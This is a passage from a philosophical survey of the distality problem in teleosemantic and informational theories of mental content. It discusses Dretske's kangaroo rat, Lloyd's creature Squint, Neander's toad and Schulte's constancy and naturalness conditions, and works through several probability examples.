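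Suppose that a snake once struck at the kangaroo rat beside a creosote bush, and the smell of creosote has produced R ever since. R now often occurs with no snake nearby, and its links to both rattlesnakes and the triggers have changed. Dretske could say that the rat has learned correctly relative to its own experience, in which creosote and snakes occurred together. Slater replied that if "experience" means how the rat represents the world, this defense assumes an account of representation that Dretske has not yet given.

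### Garson's repair

Garson thinks Dretske's argument is basically sound but badly described. Dretske allowed that R means one thing at a given time and another over time, so he seemed to give R two contents and then choose the one he preferred. Garson holds that R's content is never a finite disjunction, even for a single rat over a short period.

Garson's reason is that content ascriptions should mirror function ascriptions, and functions belong to mechanisms that a species shares. No mechanism shared by all kangaroo rats has the function of producing R in response to a particular finite list of stimuli, such as the sight, sound and scent of a snake. One rat may learn to respond to the scent and another to the scrape of scales. On his view, the rats share a mechanism with the function of producing R in response to "whatever sensory stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit".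 The association mechanism is whatever enables the rat to attach new triggers to R.

This deals well with Loewer's objection. When a rat dies, its list of learned stimuli is closed, but the shared mechanism never had the function of responding to that list. It also deals with the rat in the enclosure, which inherited the same mechanism as its wild relatives and never had much to learn. And it supports the answer to Ryder's longest list, because natural selection could not have built the mechanism to detect a list that differs from one rat to the next.

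In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that this Dretskean alternative faces two fundamental problems, which he called the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

One empirical difficulty is that the repair applies only to animals with the right kind of association mechanism. When a kangaroo rat learns the scent, the scent may come to produce R itself. But it could also produce a separate state that leads to the same leap, in which case learning would not change what triggers R. We could not tell which had happened by watching the rat jump. Slater noticed a related looseness in Dretske's account. Psychologists generally apply classical conditioning to reflexes and similar responses, but most avoidance behaviour, the kind Dretske had in mind, isn't a reflex.

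Some perceptual systems may learn few or no new triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Dretske's requirement seems to exclude states that innate perceptual systems produce. If a newborn animal sees the edge of a drop and draws back, we would like to say that its state is about the drop, but the animal has not yet done any learning that would make its list of triggers open-ended. By 1988 Dretske appeared to have given up learning as a general condition for determinate content, although he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. The objection still applies to Garson's version, because Garson presents it as an observation about some creatures and says only that the proximal disjunction is no problem for those creatures.

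Another difficulty arises if response functions can change over time. A response function is a function, acquired through selection, of producing a certain state in response to a certain cause. Garson's argument assumes that the functions relevant to R's content are species-wide, but several philosophers hold that individuals can gain new functions through learning. Dretske's 1986 theory depends on functions that arise from conditioning. Garson has argued elsewhere that the selection of neural structures during an animal's life can create functions, and Ruth Millikan has argued that a novel item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. On any of these views, a rat that learns the scent may acquire the new function of producing R in response to s3. If content mirrors these functions, R's content at any time is the disjunction of the triggers the rat has learned so far, and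 it changes whenever the rat learns a new one.

Garson could say that the inherited function takes priority over the acquired ones. This might work for kangaroo rats and snakes, which have presumably lived together long enough for such a function to evolve. It would not work for a person who learns to recognise a doorbell, because natural selection has not favoured any mechanism for detecting doorbells. In that case, any function specific enough to give the state its content has to come from learning.

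### Creosote and the fruit fly

Even for the kangaroo rat, Garson's wording does not yet allow for the mistakes that Slater described. If the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits, then it performs its function when the rat leaps away from the smell of creosote, because the association mechanism recruited that smell too. If R's content matched this function, R would be true whenever something on the rat's current list was present, and the rat would not be mistaken when it responded to the creosote or the seed pods.

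These count as mistakes only if the mechanism has a narrower function, such as recruiting and responding to *signs of rattlesnakes*. Natural selection gives some support to this description, since learning new triggers for R presumably helped ancestral kangaroo rats only because most of those triggers came from snakes.

But the association mechanism has no contact with snakes except through the stimuli that already produce R. It linked the scent to R because the scent accompanied s1 or s2. Its function could therefore be to make R respond to s1, to s2, and to whatever has regularly accompanied the existing triggers. This describes proximal stimuli without depending on a finite list. The description stays the same throughout a rat's life and from one rat to another, so neither learning nor differences between rats can rule it out.

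Dretske's remark about the fruit fly makes this description hard for him to reject. He said that the fly's light-sensitive cell helps it reach humid places by indicating darkness, and need not have the function of indicating humidity. Someone could likewise say that the rat's mechanism helps it avoid snakes by tracking what accompanies its existing triggers, and need not have the function of indicating snakes. Dretske could reply that natural selection favoured the mechanism because of the snakes. But if that reason is sufficient, it also justifies saying that the bacterium's magnet indicates oxygen-free water, without requiring a second route or any learning.

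## Does the convergence of channels make the distal cause the most probable one?

In *Simple Minds* (1989), Dan Lloyd kept Dretske's idea that several inputs help to fix the content of a state, but dropped the learning requirement. Lloyd (1987), in *Mental representation from the bottom up*, had already proposed that a device represents a single source when it changes state on receiving information from that source over several channels. A creature needs no history to meet this description, so an animal could have such states at birth.

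Lloyd also dropped the requirement that the probability be 1. In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) explains that on Lloyd's theory a state r depends on an event o only if Pr(o | r) differs from Pr(o), and r represents whichever eligible event has the highest probability given r. So the distal cause must be more probable given r than the nearer links in the causal chain, but it need not be certain. Lloyd relied partly on the several channels to make the distal cause more probable than those links.

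### Squint

Lloyd's imaginary creature Squint has to move towards light to survive. It has two light detectors with overlapping fields of view, and each occasionally fires in the dark. Both feed a structure that produces the state r only when the two detectors fire at once, and r makes Squint move forward. Squint's ancestors had one detector, so every misfire made them move forward when there was no light ahead. A second detector reduced these mistakes, because two independent detectors seldom misfire together.

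Squint meets the three conditions that Lloyd thought jointly sufficient for r to be a representation:

1. *Multiple channels.* r depends on at least two events occurring together, here the firing of the two detectors.
2. *Convergence.* All these channel events depend on a single event, such as a light in the region where the two fields overlap. If several single events qualify, r represents the one with the highest probability given r, and a tie makes r ambiguous.
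3. *Uptake.* r can cause another representation or a noticeable piece of behaviour.

Taken literally, the multiple channel condition is too easy to meet. If r depends on one detector's firing, it also depends, in Lloyd's statistical sense, on that detector's firing while an unrelated coin lands heads. Aizawa therefore takes the condition to require that r occur only when both channel events do, and some of Lloyd's wording supports this reading.

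The theory allows for error. Two lamps, one in each detector's field but neither in the overlap, can make both detectors fire. Squint then moves forward, and r is false because it represents a single light in the overlap, where there is none. The pair of lamps cannot be the content of r, since Lloyd admitted only natural events. Fertilisation, gestation and birth are parts of one natural event, reproduction, whereas giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank do not together form a natural event. The same restriction would presumably exclude *s1 or s2* from the content of the kangaroo rat's state. But this amounts to a ban on disjunctions, so jade is a difficulty for Lloyd too.

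### Both detectors, or either one

Lloyd's arrangement is an "and": both detectors must fire. Dretske's two-route organism has an "or" arrangement, in which either stimulus is enough.

Suppose that a condition F, such as a light in the overlap, is present on 100 of 1,000 occasions, so its prior probability is 0.1. Each detector fires on 90 per cent of the occasions when F is present and 10 per cent of those when it is absent, and the two are independent of each other once F's presence or absence is settled. One detector on its own then fires 90 times with F and 90 times without, so its firing gives F a probability of 90/180, or 0.5. If R requires both detectors, it occurs 81 times with F and 9 times without:

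Pr(F | both fired) = 81/(81 + 9) = 0.9

If either detector is enough, R occurs 99 times with F and 171 times without:

Pr(F | at least one fired) = 99/(99 + 171) ≈ 0.37

A second detector therefore raises the probability of F from 0.5 to 0.9 in the "and" arrangement and lowers it to 0.37 in the "or" arrangement. But the "or" arrangement misses F only 1 time in 100, compared with 19 in 100 for the "and" arrangement, so it may be a good trade-off for an animal that has to avoid snakes.

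F is not the most probable condition in either case. When R requires both detectors, the probability that both fired, given R, is 90/90. When either detector is enough, the probability that at least one fired, given R, is 270/270.

The "and" arrangement also conflicts with Dretske's 1981 argument, which relied on R leaving each particular proximal stimulus uncertain. If R requires both detectors to fire, it guarantees that each of them did. In the "or" arrangement, the probability that a given detector fired is 180/270, or about 0.67. That is less than 1, as Dretske wanted, but well above the 0.37 probability of F. F would be more probable than the firing of a given detector only if the rate of false alarms fell from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent.

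### Reliability without a second channel

Aizawa imagines that Squint loses one detector in an accident and that surgeons can perform only one operation. They could split the remaining channel into two noisier ones, giving Squint several channels again but making r misfire more often than if they had left it alone. Or they could improve the remaining channel, making r more reliable but leaving Squint with only one. If several channels matter because they increase reliability, the better single channel should be just as good. A detector that still catches F 90 per cent of the time but has false alarms only 1 per cent of the time gives F a probability of 90/(90 + 9), or about 0.91. This is slightly better than two ordinary detectors joined by an "and", and it misses F less often.

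Lloyd could require reliability rather than a certain number of channels. But reliability comes in degrees, and Aizawa thinks representation typically does not. Since Lloyd rejected Dretske's threshold of 100 per cent, he would have to explain why a lower one, such as 67, 75 or 90 per cent, is enough.

Lloyd could instead require several channels for their own sake. Aizawa responds with the case of a person who hears with only one ear but can describe a trumpet solo and carry on a conversation much as anyone else can. Lloyd might count the many nerve cells that carry signals from the ear as separate channels. However, those channels converge on the vibration of the eardrum, or of the small bones behind it, so the convergence condition would make the listener's state about the ear and not the trumpet. Lloyd offered only sufficient conditions, so this listener is not strictly a counterexample,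 but the case suggests that something other than the number of channels explains why hearing can be about trumpets. The case is less of a problem for Dretske, whose argument from constancy needs several routes but not several channels.

Aizawa also describes some dominoes that meet all three of Lloyd's conditions. Domino O knocks over T1 and T2, and domino R falls only if both of them fall. R then sets off a row of five more dominoes, and the last one starts a motor that moves the whole box. R's fall carries the information that O fell. Aizawa argues that it means this only in the sense in which the fall of any domino in the row means that the one before it fell.

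Lloyd could accept that dominoes represent things, but the example shows how little the uptake condition requires. Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, objects that the condition requires only that the state do something, no matter what, so probabilities alone fix the content. He imagines a frog that has one brain state for gnats and another for moths but uses both only to aim its body and tongue. Because the frog uses the two states in the same way, Anderson thinks each represents at most *gnat or moth*. His own theory makes content depend on what the animal uses a state to act on. This theory favours the gnat over its image on the retina as the content, but it doesn't depend on the number of channels.

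### The light and its arrival

Aizawa's most direct objection is that a lamp in the overlap is not the most probable event given r. Light can trigger r only by travelling from the lamp to the detectors, so he concludes that, given r, light passing from the overlap to the detectors must be more probable than a lamp there.

The objection can't be right as worded, because light passing *from a lamp in the overlap* to the detectors entails that there was a lamp in the overlap, and an event is never more probable than one it entails. The objection works better if we describe the light's arrival without mentioning its source. Light reaches both detectors when one lamp shines in the overlap or when two lamps shine outside it. So if misfires are rare, light reaching both detectors is more probable, given r, than a lamp in the overlap.

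Lloyd might reply that light reaching the two detectors is a pair of arrivals, and so not a natural event. Aizawa argues that light passing from the overlap to both detectors is a single natural event by Lloyd's own standards, since we can describe it without a plural noun or a conjunction. But that description mentions the overlap, and under that description the event can't be more probable than the lamp.

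Lloyd still has to deal with the light immediately around the lamp, another of the rival contents on Aizawa's list. This light is as much a single event as the lamp's shining, and it is there whenever the lamp shines. The two are therefore almost equally probable, which makes r ambiguous. Convergence can move the content outwards only to about the point where the channels separate. In the most favourable case for Lloyd, someone both sees and hears a bell, and that point is the bell itself because light and sound leave it separately.

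It is not even true in general that nearer links are more probable than farther ones. Roche and Sober examined a rule much like Lloyd's, on which the content is whatever has the highest probability given the state, and proved that it can favour the distal cause over a proximal one. Suppose that a lamp shines on 900 of 1,000 occasions and that fog blocks its light half the time. R occurs on 90 per cent of the occasions when light arrives and misfires on 20 per cent of the rest:

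- R occurs 405 times when light arrives.
- R occurs 90 times when the lamp shines behind fog.
- R occurs 20 times when the lamp is off.

Given R, the probability that the lamp is on is 495/515, or 0.96, and the probability that light arrives is only 405/515, or 0.79. The lamp is more probable because it is nearly always on (its prior probability is 0.9), which is a poor reason to say that R represents it. Roche and Sober consider passing their test a minor victory.

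Choosing the most probable condition also favours vague contents over specific ones. Roche and Sober found that their rule does not solve the disjunction problem, because *dog or distant fox* is never less probable than *dog*. Aizawa similarly objects that, given r, the presence of some physical object is more probable than the presence of a bird. Without a further restriction, no state would represent anything as specific as a bird.

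### Information about the whole and about the parts

Probability given R is only one measure of how closely a state is tied to a condition. Another is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing whether one thing has occurred reduces uncertainty about another. It takes account of occasions when R is absent as well as those when it is present. For two variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) log₂ [Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))]

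where the sum runs over all the combinations of their values. The unit is the bit, and learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit.

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says what happens along a chain. Let P be the total proximal state, meaning everything at the input surface that affects R. If F affects R only through P, then

I(F; R) ≤ I(P; R)

Once we know P, learning about F gives us no further information about R. So P carries at least as much information about R as F does. This holds however many channels there are, because P includes all of them.

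However, P in the inequality is the *total* proximal state, and R may carry less information about any single part of it than about F. The two detectors show this, with P as the record of which of them fired:

| | Both must fire | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of F, given R | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Probability that detector 1 fired, given R | 1 | 0.67 |
| Information between R and F | 0.29 bits | 0.20 bits |
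| Information between R and detector 1 | 0.26 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Information between R and both detectors together | 0.44 bits | 0.84 bits |

In the "and" arrangement, R carries slightly more information about F than about detector 1, even though R guarantees that detector 1 fired. This is because R's absence is also informative. When R does not occur, the probability of F is only about 2 per cent, but there is still a 10 per cent chance that detector 1 fired without its partner. On this measure, then, Lloyd's convergence ties R more closely to the light than to either detector. In the "or" arrangement, with detectors this noisy, R is tied more closely to each detector than to F. In both arrangements, R is tied most closely to the two detectors taken together.

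The two detectors fire together on 90 of the 1,000 occasions, whereas independent detectors that fired just as often would fire together on about 32. F explains this difference, and *both fired* does not. Usher's *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* credits SINBAD, Dan Ryder's model of the cortex, with showing how the brain might develop detectors that respond to correlated properties, and so correspond to the sources of the correlations. A theory of content along these lines could choose F because it explains why the channels agree, rather than because it is the most probable condition. The theory would still need to choose between the lamp and the light immediately around it, since either would explain the agreement.

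### Wrong distality in later statistical theories

Marius Usher, Chris Eliasmith and Robert Rupert later proposed theories that compare probabilities, as Lloyd's does, but do not require several channels. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that these theories attribute content at the wrong distance, usually too near. They call this the wrong distality attribution problem.

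In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. In Artiga and Sebastián's restatement, a representation R represents a stimulus S if S makes R more probable than any other stimulus does, and R makes S more probable than any other representation does. A brain state that dogs trigger more reliably than wolves or fat cats do can therefore represent dogs, but a state that responds to all mammals cannot, because a dog is less probable given that state than given the more selective one.

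Eliasmith (2005) bases content partly on what he calls the statistical dependence hypothesis. As Artiga and Sebastián explain it, a neural state represents the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. In Rupert's (1999) theory, which applies to natural kinds, a state represents the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it.

Artiga and Sebastián's example is a network in the fusiform face area, which neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose faces activate this network more reliably than any other object does. The network will normally depend even more strongly on the cells in the thalamus that are active whenever a face is in view. The theories then imply that the network represents activity in the thalamus. Excluding other brain states as possible contents would not solve the problem, because the content might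 still be *face-looking thing*.

Roche and Sober, who note that Artiga and Sebastián assert this stronger dependence without proving it, prove it for theories that compare how probable each cause makes the state. Let R be the state, X the face, and P the link between face and network, and suppose that P screens off X from R. Then Pr(R | X) is a weighted average of Pr(R | P) and Pr(R | not-P). Since P makes R more probable, this average can't exceed Pr(R | P). Roche and Sober also tested eight purely probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none solved both the distality problem and the disjunction problem.

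The proof requires P to be the whole link between face and network, which is easy to overlook. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga discuss a brain state that represents a red moving object and arises from two earlier states, one for colour and one for motion. They argue that the motion state must make the combined state at least as probable as a red moving object does. But suppose that a tenth of moving things are red and the system makes no errors. Then the motion state leads to the combined state only a tenth of the time, while a red moving object always leads to it. Because this is an "and" arrangement, the motion state is only part of the link, like one of Squint's detectors. Their objection does hold for the colour and motion states taken together.

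Artiga and Sebastián argue that Rupert's restriction to natural kinds does not solve the problem of unwanted contents. They say that photons and types of neural state may well be natural kinds, in which case the restriction does not exclude them. If they are not, it excludes too much, since people can think about photons and neurons.

Eliasmith saw the difficulty and added the condition that what a state represents must not fall under the system's computational description. Activity in the thalamus is computationally related to activity in the cortex, so the cortex would not represent it. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations in terms of representations, so the condition would assume what the theory should explain. Eliasmith could adopt a different view of computation, but the condition would also prevent one brain state from representing another to which it is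 computationally related, and some theories of consciousness require such representation. The most serious problem for distality is that light and face-looking things are outside the system, so the condition does not exclude them as alternatives to the face.

Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function, since a state might have the function of representing something more distal than the condition it correlates with best. They add that it would then be unclear whether information played any important part in the theory, because states would correlate most strongly with proximal causes but have distal contents.

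## Do constancy mechanisms with selected functions single out the distal cause?

A theory that relies on function still has to explain why a perceptual system has the function of responding to objects rather than to the light they reflect. Peter Schulte tried to explain this in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), which combines Dretske's idea about constancy with Karen Neander's theory of perceptual content.

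### What the toad's visual system responds to

On Neander's view, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. In Schulte's version, which Balthazar quotes, a perceptual representation R has the content *something D is present* if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to things that are D, and because they are D. A system responds to a thing when that thing causes the system to do something.

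Neander's main example was the toad's T5(2) cells, which are midbrain cells that become active when the toad snaps at a worm. She used counterfactuals to decide which of the worm's properties the cells respond to. A small strip of cardboard moving lengthwise would have activated them, although it is neither a worm nor food, while food of the wrong shape would not have. So the cells respond to the worm because it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, and their activity represents these properties.

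This approach avoids two of Dretske's difficulties. The animal's ancestral history determines the content, so a false alarm today doesn't change it, and the state doesn't have to indicate its content with a probability of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. On Neander's theory, the frog's state is false in these cases, however often they happen. The state can also have its content from birth, whereas Dretske seemed to require a period of learning.

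But the retinal patterns are still a problem. Neander accepted that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another is selected for doing both, so on the theory so far, the T5(2) cells represent both the worm and its retinal pattern.

Neander took the content to be the prey rather than the retinal pattern because the system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to prey, and not the other way round. Garson describes the same asymmetry in terms of information. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa, which also makes the farther cause the content.

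### Insects that turn red

Neander's rule moves the content outwards, and Schulte argued that it can move the content too far. He imagined toads that need potassium and insects that turn red whenever they eat it. The toads have therefore evolved to snap only at the red insects.

An ordinary toad's visual system does not respond to the food value of its prey, because a worm's nutrients don't affect how the worm looks. In Schulte's example, potassium makes the insect red, and the redness causes activity in the toad's midbrain, so the potassium is one of the causes of that activity. The toad's visual system responds to red as a means of responding to potassium. By Neander's rule, the toad's state therefore means that something rich in potassium is present, not that something red is.

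Neander could accept this result, but it fits badly with the rest of her view. She held that perceptual states represent surface features such as size, shape and colour, on the grounds that mainstream theories of vision assume that a visual system represents an object's surface features before any of its deeper properties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that real cases, such as smell, may raise the same problem. Molecules drift from a rotting fruit to a fly, whose sense of smell presumably evolved to respond to the fruit by responding to the molecules. Under Neander's rule, the fly's olfactory state would then represent the fruit, even if it seems to represent only an odour.

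### Three conditions and a toad

Schulte kept Neander's basic theory but replaced her rule with three conditions that use the notion of a normal cause. A normal cause of a state is of the same type as the causes that produced the state on the ancestral occasions that led natural selection to favour the system. Schulte counted something as a normal cause only if it was present on all those occasions.

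1. *Constancy.* A constancy mechanism produces the state.
2. *Naturalness.* The state represents its most natural normal cause, which Schulte took to be the least disjunctive one.
3. *Immediacy.* If several equally natural causes remain, the state represents the one nearest to it in the causal chain.

Schulte applied the constancy condition to a toad looking at an object 1 cm high. By trigonometry, the object takes up 2 degrees of the toad's visual field from about 29 cm away and 32 degrees from about 1.7 cm away. The T5(2) cells respond in both cases. The prey was present every time, but ancestral toads met it at many distances, so no particular retinal pattern was always present and none is a normal cause. Schulte concluded, in a passage that both Balthazar and Garson quote, that the distal state is "the only external state that qualifies as a normal cause" of the cells' activity.

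As with the tennis ball, the visual system must combine image size with cues to distance, since a speck 0.6 mm high and 1.7 cm away also takes up 2 degrees. T5(2) cells may not reflect this combination, although the example suggests they do. Physiologists have found that toads trying to catch an object respond to its actual size, but that neural activity in paralysed toads depends on visual angle. Paralysis may deprive the toad of some cues to distance, or constancy may arise at a later stage of processing. If it arises later, Schulte's argument applies to a state that follows the activity of these cells. He would then need to change his example, though his theory could still be correct.

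Schulte's argument has the same form and the same gap as Dretske's 1981 argument, but it uses a set of ancestral occasions in place of a probability of 1. As Balthazar notes, the proximal disjunction was also present on all of those occasions. Whenever a toad's ancestor responded to prey, its retina had a 2-degree image with cues to a distance of 29 cm, or a 4-degree image with cues to a distance of 14 cm, or another combination on the list.

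Neander's counterfactuals do not remove the disjunction. On an occasion when the image was 2 degrees high, the cells would have responded just the same if it had been 4 degrees high, with cues to a distance of 14 cm. So the image activated the cells because it was one of the combinations on the list, not because it was 2 degrees high in particular. The method that showed that the cells respond to the worm's shape and not its food value therefore suggests that, at the level of the retina, they respond to the disjunction and not to any one pattern.

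Schulte added the naturalness condition because he saw that the constancy condition does not exclude the disjunction of proximal causes. A single description, *a small elongated thing moving lengthwise*, covers the distal cause, whereas describing the proximal causes takes a very long list.

### Why the order of the conditions matters

Schulte has to apply naturalness before immediacy. The toad's retina is nearer to its midbrain than the insect is, so applying immediacy first would select the disjunction of retinal patterns. Immediacy can therefore only decide between equally natural causes. In the potassium example, Schulte treated *there is a red speck* and *there is a potassium-rich snack* as equally natural, and immediacy then selected the red speck because the insect's colour comes later in the causal chain than its potassium.

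Being red and being rich in potassium are probably not equally natural properties. Potassium is a chemical element, so being rich in it is about as unified a property as an insect could have, whereas things can be red in many physically different ways. If naturalness comes first, it seems to favour potassium, which is the result Schulte objected to in Neander's account.

Schulte could point out that the insects may all owe their colour to one pigment, which would be a fairly natural property too. But Neander's counterfactuals imply that the toad's cells respond to the redness, not the pigment, since an insect that was red for some other reason would also activate them. He would do better to require only that the candidates be natural *enough*, and then choose the nearest of those. He would have to specify a threshold of naturalness that colour meets and the list of retinal patterns does not.

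Immediacy can also move the content slightly too near. Light leaves the insect's surface in a patch that is 1 cm high, whether the toad is 29 cm away or 1.7 cm away. This patch was there on every ancestral occasion, can be described without a long list, and is nearer to the toad than the insect is. If it is as natural as the insect's own size and shape, immediacy makes it the content. Lloyd faced the same difficulty with the light immediately around a lamp. Schulte could reply that the patch is less natural because its brightness and colour change with the lighting while the insect stays the same. That seems reasonable, but it makes his account depend even more on naturalness.

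### Constancy or any many-to-one mapping?

In 2019, Garson raised three objections to Schulte's theory, one against each condition. Schulte replied in 2022 that all three objections fail.

Garson objected that the constancy condition restricts Dretske's earlier proposal without explanation. Dretske's 1986 argument requires only a mechanism that turns many different inputs into one state. A constancy mechanism is one way to do this, and in the standard examples it works within a single sense. The kangaroo rat can enter the same state by seeing, hearing or touching a rattlesnake, so no constancy mechanism of the standard kind produces that state. But Schulte's reasoning about the toad applies equally well to the rat, because the snake is always present while the stimuli vary. If this reasoning works without constancy, it doesn't justify requiring constancy.

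Garson compared this to a dispute about knowledge. Suppose someone argues that knowledge requires true belief, because nobody can know what is false or know what they don't believe. Someone else replies that knowledge requires *justified* true belief, and gives the same two reasons. The conclusion may be correct, but those reasons do not support adding justification.

Garson himself suggested the obvious defence on Schulte's behalf, which is that Schulte meant to explain only sensory and perceptual representations, and a state that sight, hearing and touch can each produce is not one of those. Garson answered that the disagreement might then be about philosophical method. If a small change would make a narrow theory general, he prefers the general one, because it shows what apparently different cases have in common.

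The defence is fair, but it doesn't cover all of Dretske's cases. Dretske also allowed for a single sense that uses different signs of the same thing. Suppose a kangaroo rat enters the same visual state when it sees either a snake's coils or a fresh track in the sand. This is a many-to-one mapping within vision, but it doesn't look like constancy. If the state is perceptual, Schulte still needs a reason to treat it differently from the toad's.

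A constancy mechanism may differ in a relevant way from a mechanism with two triggers. The toad's visual system combines image size with distance, so it can respond correctly to prey at combinations of size, distance and angle that none of its ancestors encountered. A mechanism with two triggers could be two reflexes that share an output, and it would work the same way even if one of the triggers had no connection with snakes. A constancy mechanism therefore gives better evidence that the system is tracking something beyond its inputs. But this is a separate argument, based on how the mapping works. Garson is right that the lack of a common pattern in the inputs does not establish this conclusion.

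### Causes that are too distant

Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible but thinks it addresses a different problem. Carolyn Price had called the problem of causes that are too distant the "far-out" version of the distality problem. Garson replies that *there is a red speck* and *there is a potassium-rich snack* are both about the same insect and differ only in the property they attribute to it. Choosing between them is therefore part of the vertical problem, and a solution to the distality problem need not settle it.

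That seems right for the potassium insects, although the potassium is also an earlier link in the causal chain. It is not right for every cause that is too distant. Suppose the insects turn red only after drinking from a certain pool, and snapping at red insects helped ancestral toads by keeping them near the water. The pool and the insect are different objects. If the toad's visual system evolved to respond to the insects as a means of responding to the pool, Neander's rule implies that the toad's state is about the pool, which is a mistake about distance in Garson's own sense. The fruit and its odour are also different things, as are the button and the bell in Dretske's original example.

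A complete theory therefore needs some way to stop the content from moving too far out. Dretske used the example of the cut wire for this, and Schulte uses immediacy. A many-to-one mapping doesn't help, because the pool is as much a part of every route as the insect is. Garson recommends replacing the rule in Neander's theory with Dretske's solution, but the resulting theory would favour neither the insect nor the pool.

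### Is the naturalness condition ad hoc?

The most important of the three objections concerns naturalness, since this is the condition that excludes the proximal disjunction. Garson agrees that the condition gives the right result, but he objects that Schulte simply stipulates it, without deriving it from any deep principle about how we attribute content or any fact about the kinds of creatures there are. Dretske's appeal to learning, by contrast, starts from a fact about some animals, though Schulte's objections to Garson's repair of that appeal show that it has problems of its own.

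Schulte's condition is at least better than the plain ban on disjunctions that Ryder attacked with the example of jade. Schulte's theory covers only perceptual states, whereas people apply the concept *jade* partly on the basis of what they know about minerals. His condition is also comparative, since it requires only that a state represent the least disjunctive of its normal causes, which may itself be disjunctive.

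The comparison helps with colour, which Ryder thought an even harder case than jade. Suppose five physically different kinds of surface look red to an animal whose ancestors saw each in 100 kinds of lighting. The distal cause is then a disjunction of five kinds of surface, but the proximal cause may be a disjunction of up to 500 patterns of light. Neither cause is perfectly natural, but the distal one is much less disjunctive.

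Counting alternatives in this way requires a standard for what counts as one, and for Schulte that standard cannot depend on our vocabulary. He needs some properties to be more natural than others, whatever words people have for them. This notion was in use before Schulte applied it to toads. In the 1980s David Lewis used it to choose between interpretations of a language that fit its speakers' behaviour equally well. He preferred interpretations that assign more natural properties to the speakers' words.

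But Garson can accept this and still object that naturalness has nothing to do with function. Neander's theory was supposed to derive the content of a perceptual state from what the system that produces it was selected to do. Ancestral toads caught prey by responding to the images on the list, and by her own principle natural selection favoured their visual systems for responding to both the prey and the images. The function gives no reason to prefer the prey to the list, so Schulte has to appeal to naturalness. If he is right, a history of selection and a ranking of properties together determine content, and he has to explain why the ranking should matter to what a toad perceives.

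One could explain it by showing that distal contents are more useful in explaining what animals do. If the toad's state is about something 3 cm in front of it, we can explain why its tongue lands where it does, and why it lands short when the toad has misjudged the distance. A defender of the list could explain the same movements by adding facts about which objects cause which images, but would then have to mention the objects. Schulte's *Mental Content* (2023) ends by considering a recent "explanatory turn" in the debate and its implications for representations in basic cognitive systems. Defending naturalness this way would make the condition less ad hoc, but it would also make content depend partly on what we need it to explain.

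The theory still needs constancy, even though naturalness is what excludes the disjunction. If the toad's ancestors had only ever received one retinal pattern, like the animals in Balthazar's example of unchanging light, that pattern might well be as natural as the prey, and immediacy would select it because it is nearer. Constancy prevents this by making the proximal causes so varied that only a long disjunction can cover them.

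All of this assumes that the best proximal rival is a long list of different retinal patterns. If those patterns shared a simple property, the naturalness condition would give us much less reason to favour the prey. Balthazar argues that some constancy mechanisms work by responding to such a property.

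## Is there a proximal pattern that stays constant too?

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the lighting as well as on the surface. In a simple case, its intensity, or luminance, is the illumination (the intensity of the light that falls on the surface) multiplied by the surface's reflectance (the proportion of that light it reflects). Reflectance is close to 1 for white surfaces and close to 0 for black ones. A luminance of 3 could come from a white surface under an illumination of 3, a middle-grey one with a reflectance of 0.5 under an illumination of 6, or a darker one with a reflectance of 0.3 under an illumination of 10.

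The eye receives only the product, and nobody can recover two unknown numbers from their product alone. Vision scientists call this kind of difficulty an inverse projection problem. Balthazar mentions that the real problem is harder, because whatever lies between the object and the eye can change the light, and two physically different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same effect on the receptors in the retina. To achieve constancy, a visual system must therefore use something besides the surface's luminance. Balthazar argues against Schulte that the system typically uses a relation within the proximal stimulus, and that this relation stays as constant as the surface does.

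### Two surfaces and one ratio

Suppose two surfaces side by side fill the field of view. Surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5. At first an even illumination of 6 falls on both, so the luminances at the eye are 6 and 3. Then the illumination drops to 3, and the luminances drop to 3 and 1.5. A creature that responded only to luminance would have no constancy, because A now reflects as much light to the eye as B did before, and so A would look the way B did then.

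Another creature's visual system follows a rule from an early hypothesis about how constancy works, treating the brightest region in view as white and grading the other regions by comparison. A's region is the brightest both times, so A keeps looking white. B's region is half as bright as A's both times, so B keeps looking middle grey. The creature achieves constancy by using a 2:1 ratio that was present in the light both times.

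The rule gives correct results only if the illumination is even and something white is in view. Suppose instead that the illumination is 3 on A and 9 on B, perhaps because A is in shadow. The luminances are now 3 and 4.5. B looks white although it is grey, and A looks light grey, with an apparent reflectance of 3/4.5, or about 0.67.

| Illumination on A and B | Luminance from A and B | Ratio | Apparent reflectance of A and B |
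|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | 2:1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | 2:1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | 2:3 | 0.67 and 1 |

Let R be the state in which a surface looks white to this creature. Under even illumination, A produces R once with a luminance of 6 and once with a luminance of 3, so the two occasions don't share a luminance. Dretske and Schulte would expect this, and would conclude that the occasions share the white surface. But they also share a proximal condition, since A's region is the brightest in view both times.

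The relation accompanies R more reliably than whiteness does. Under the uneven illumination, the grey surface produces R and the white one doesn't. Schulte can set such errors aside, because on his theory content depends only on the ancestral occasions that led natural selection to favour the visual system. On those occasions the surface was white and its region was also the brightest, and the creature's visual system responded to the white surface by responding to the relation. Balthazar concludes that the system has the function of responding to the relation as much as to the surface.

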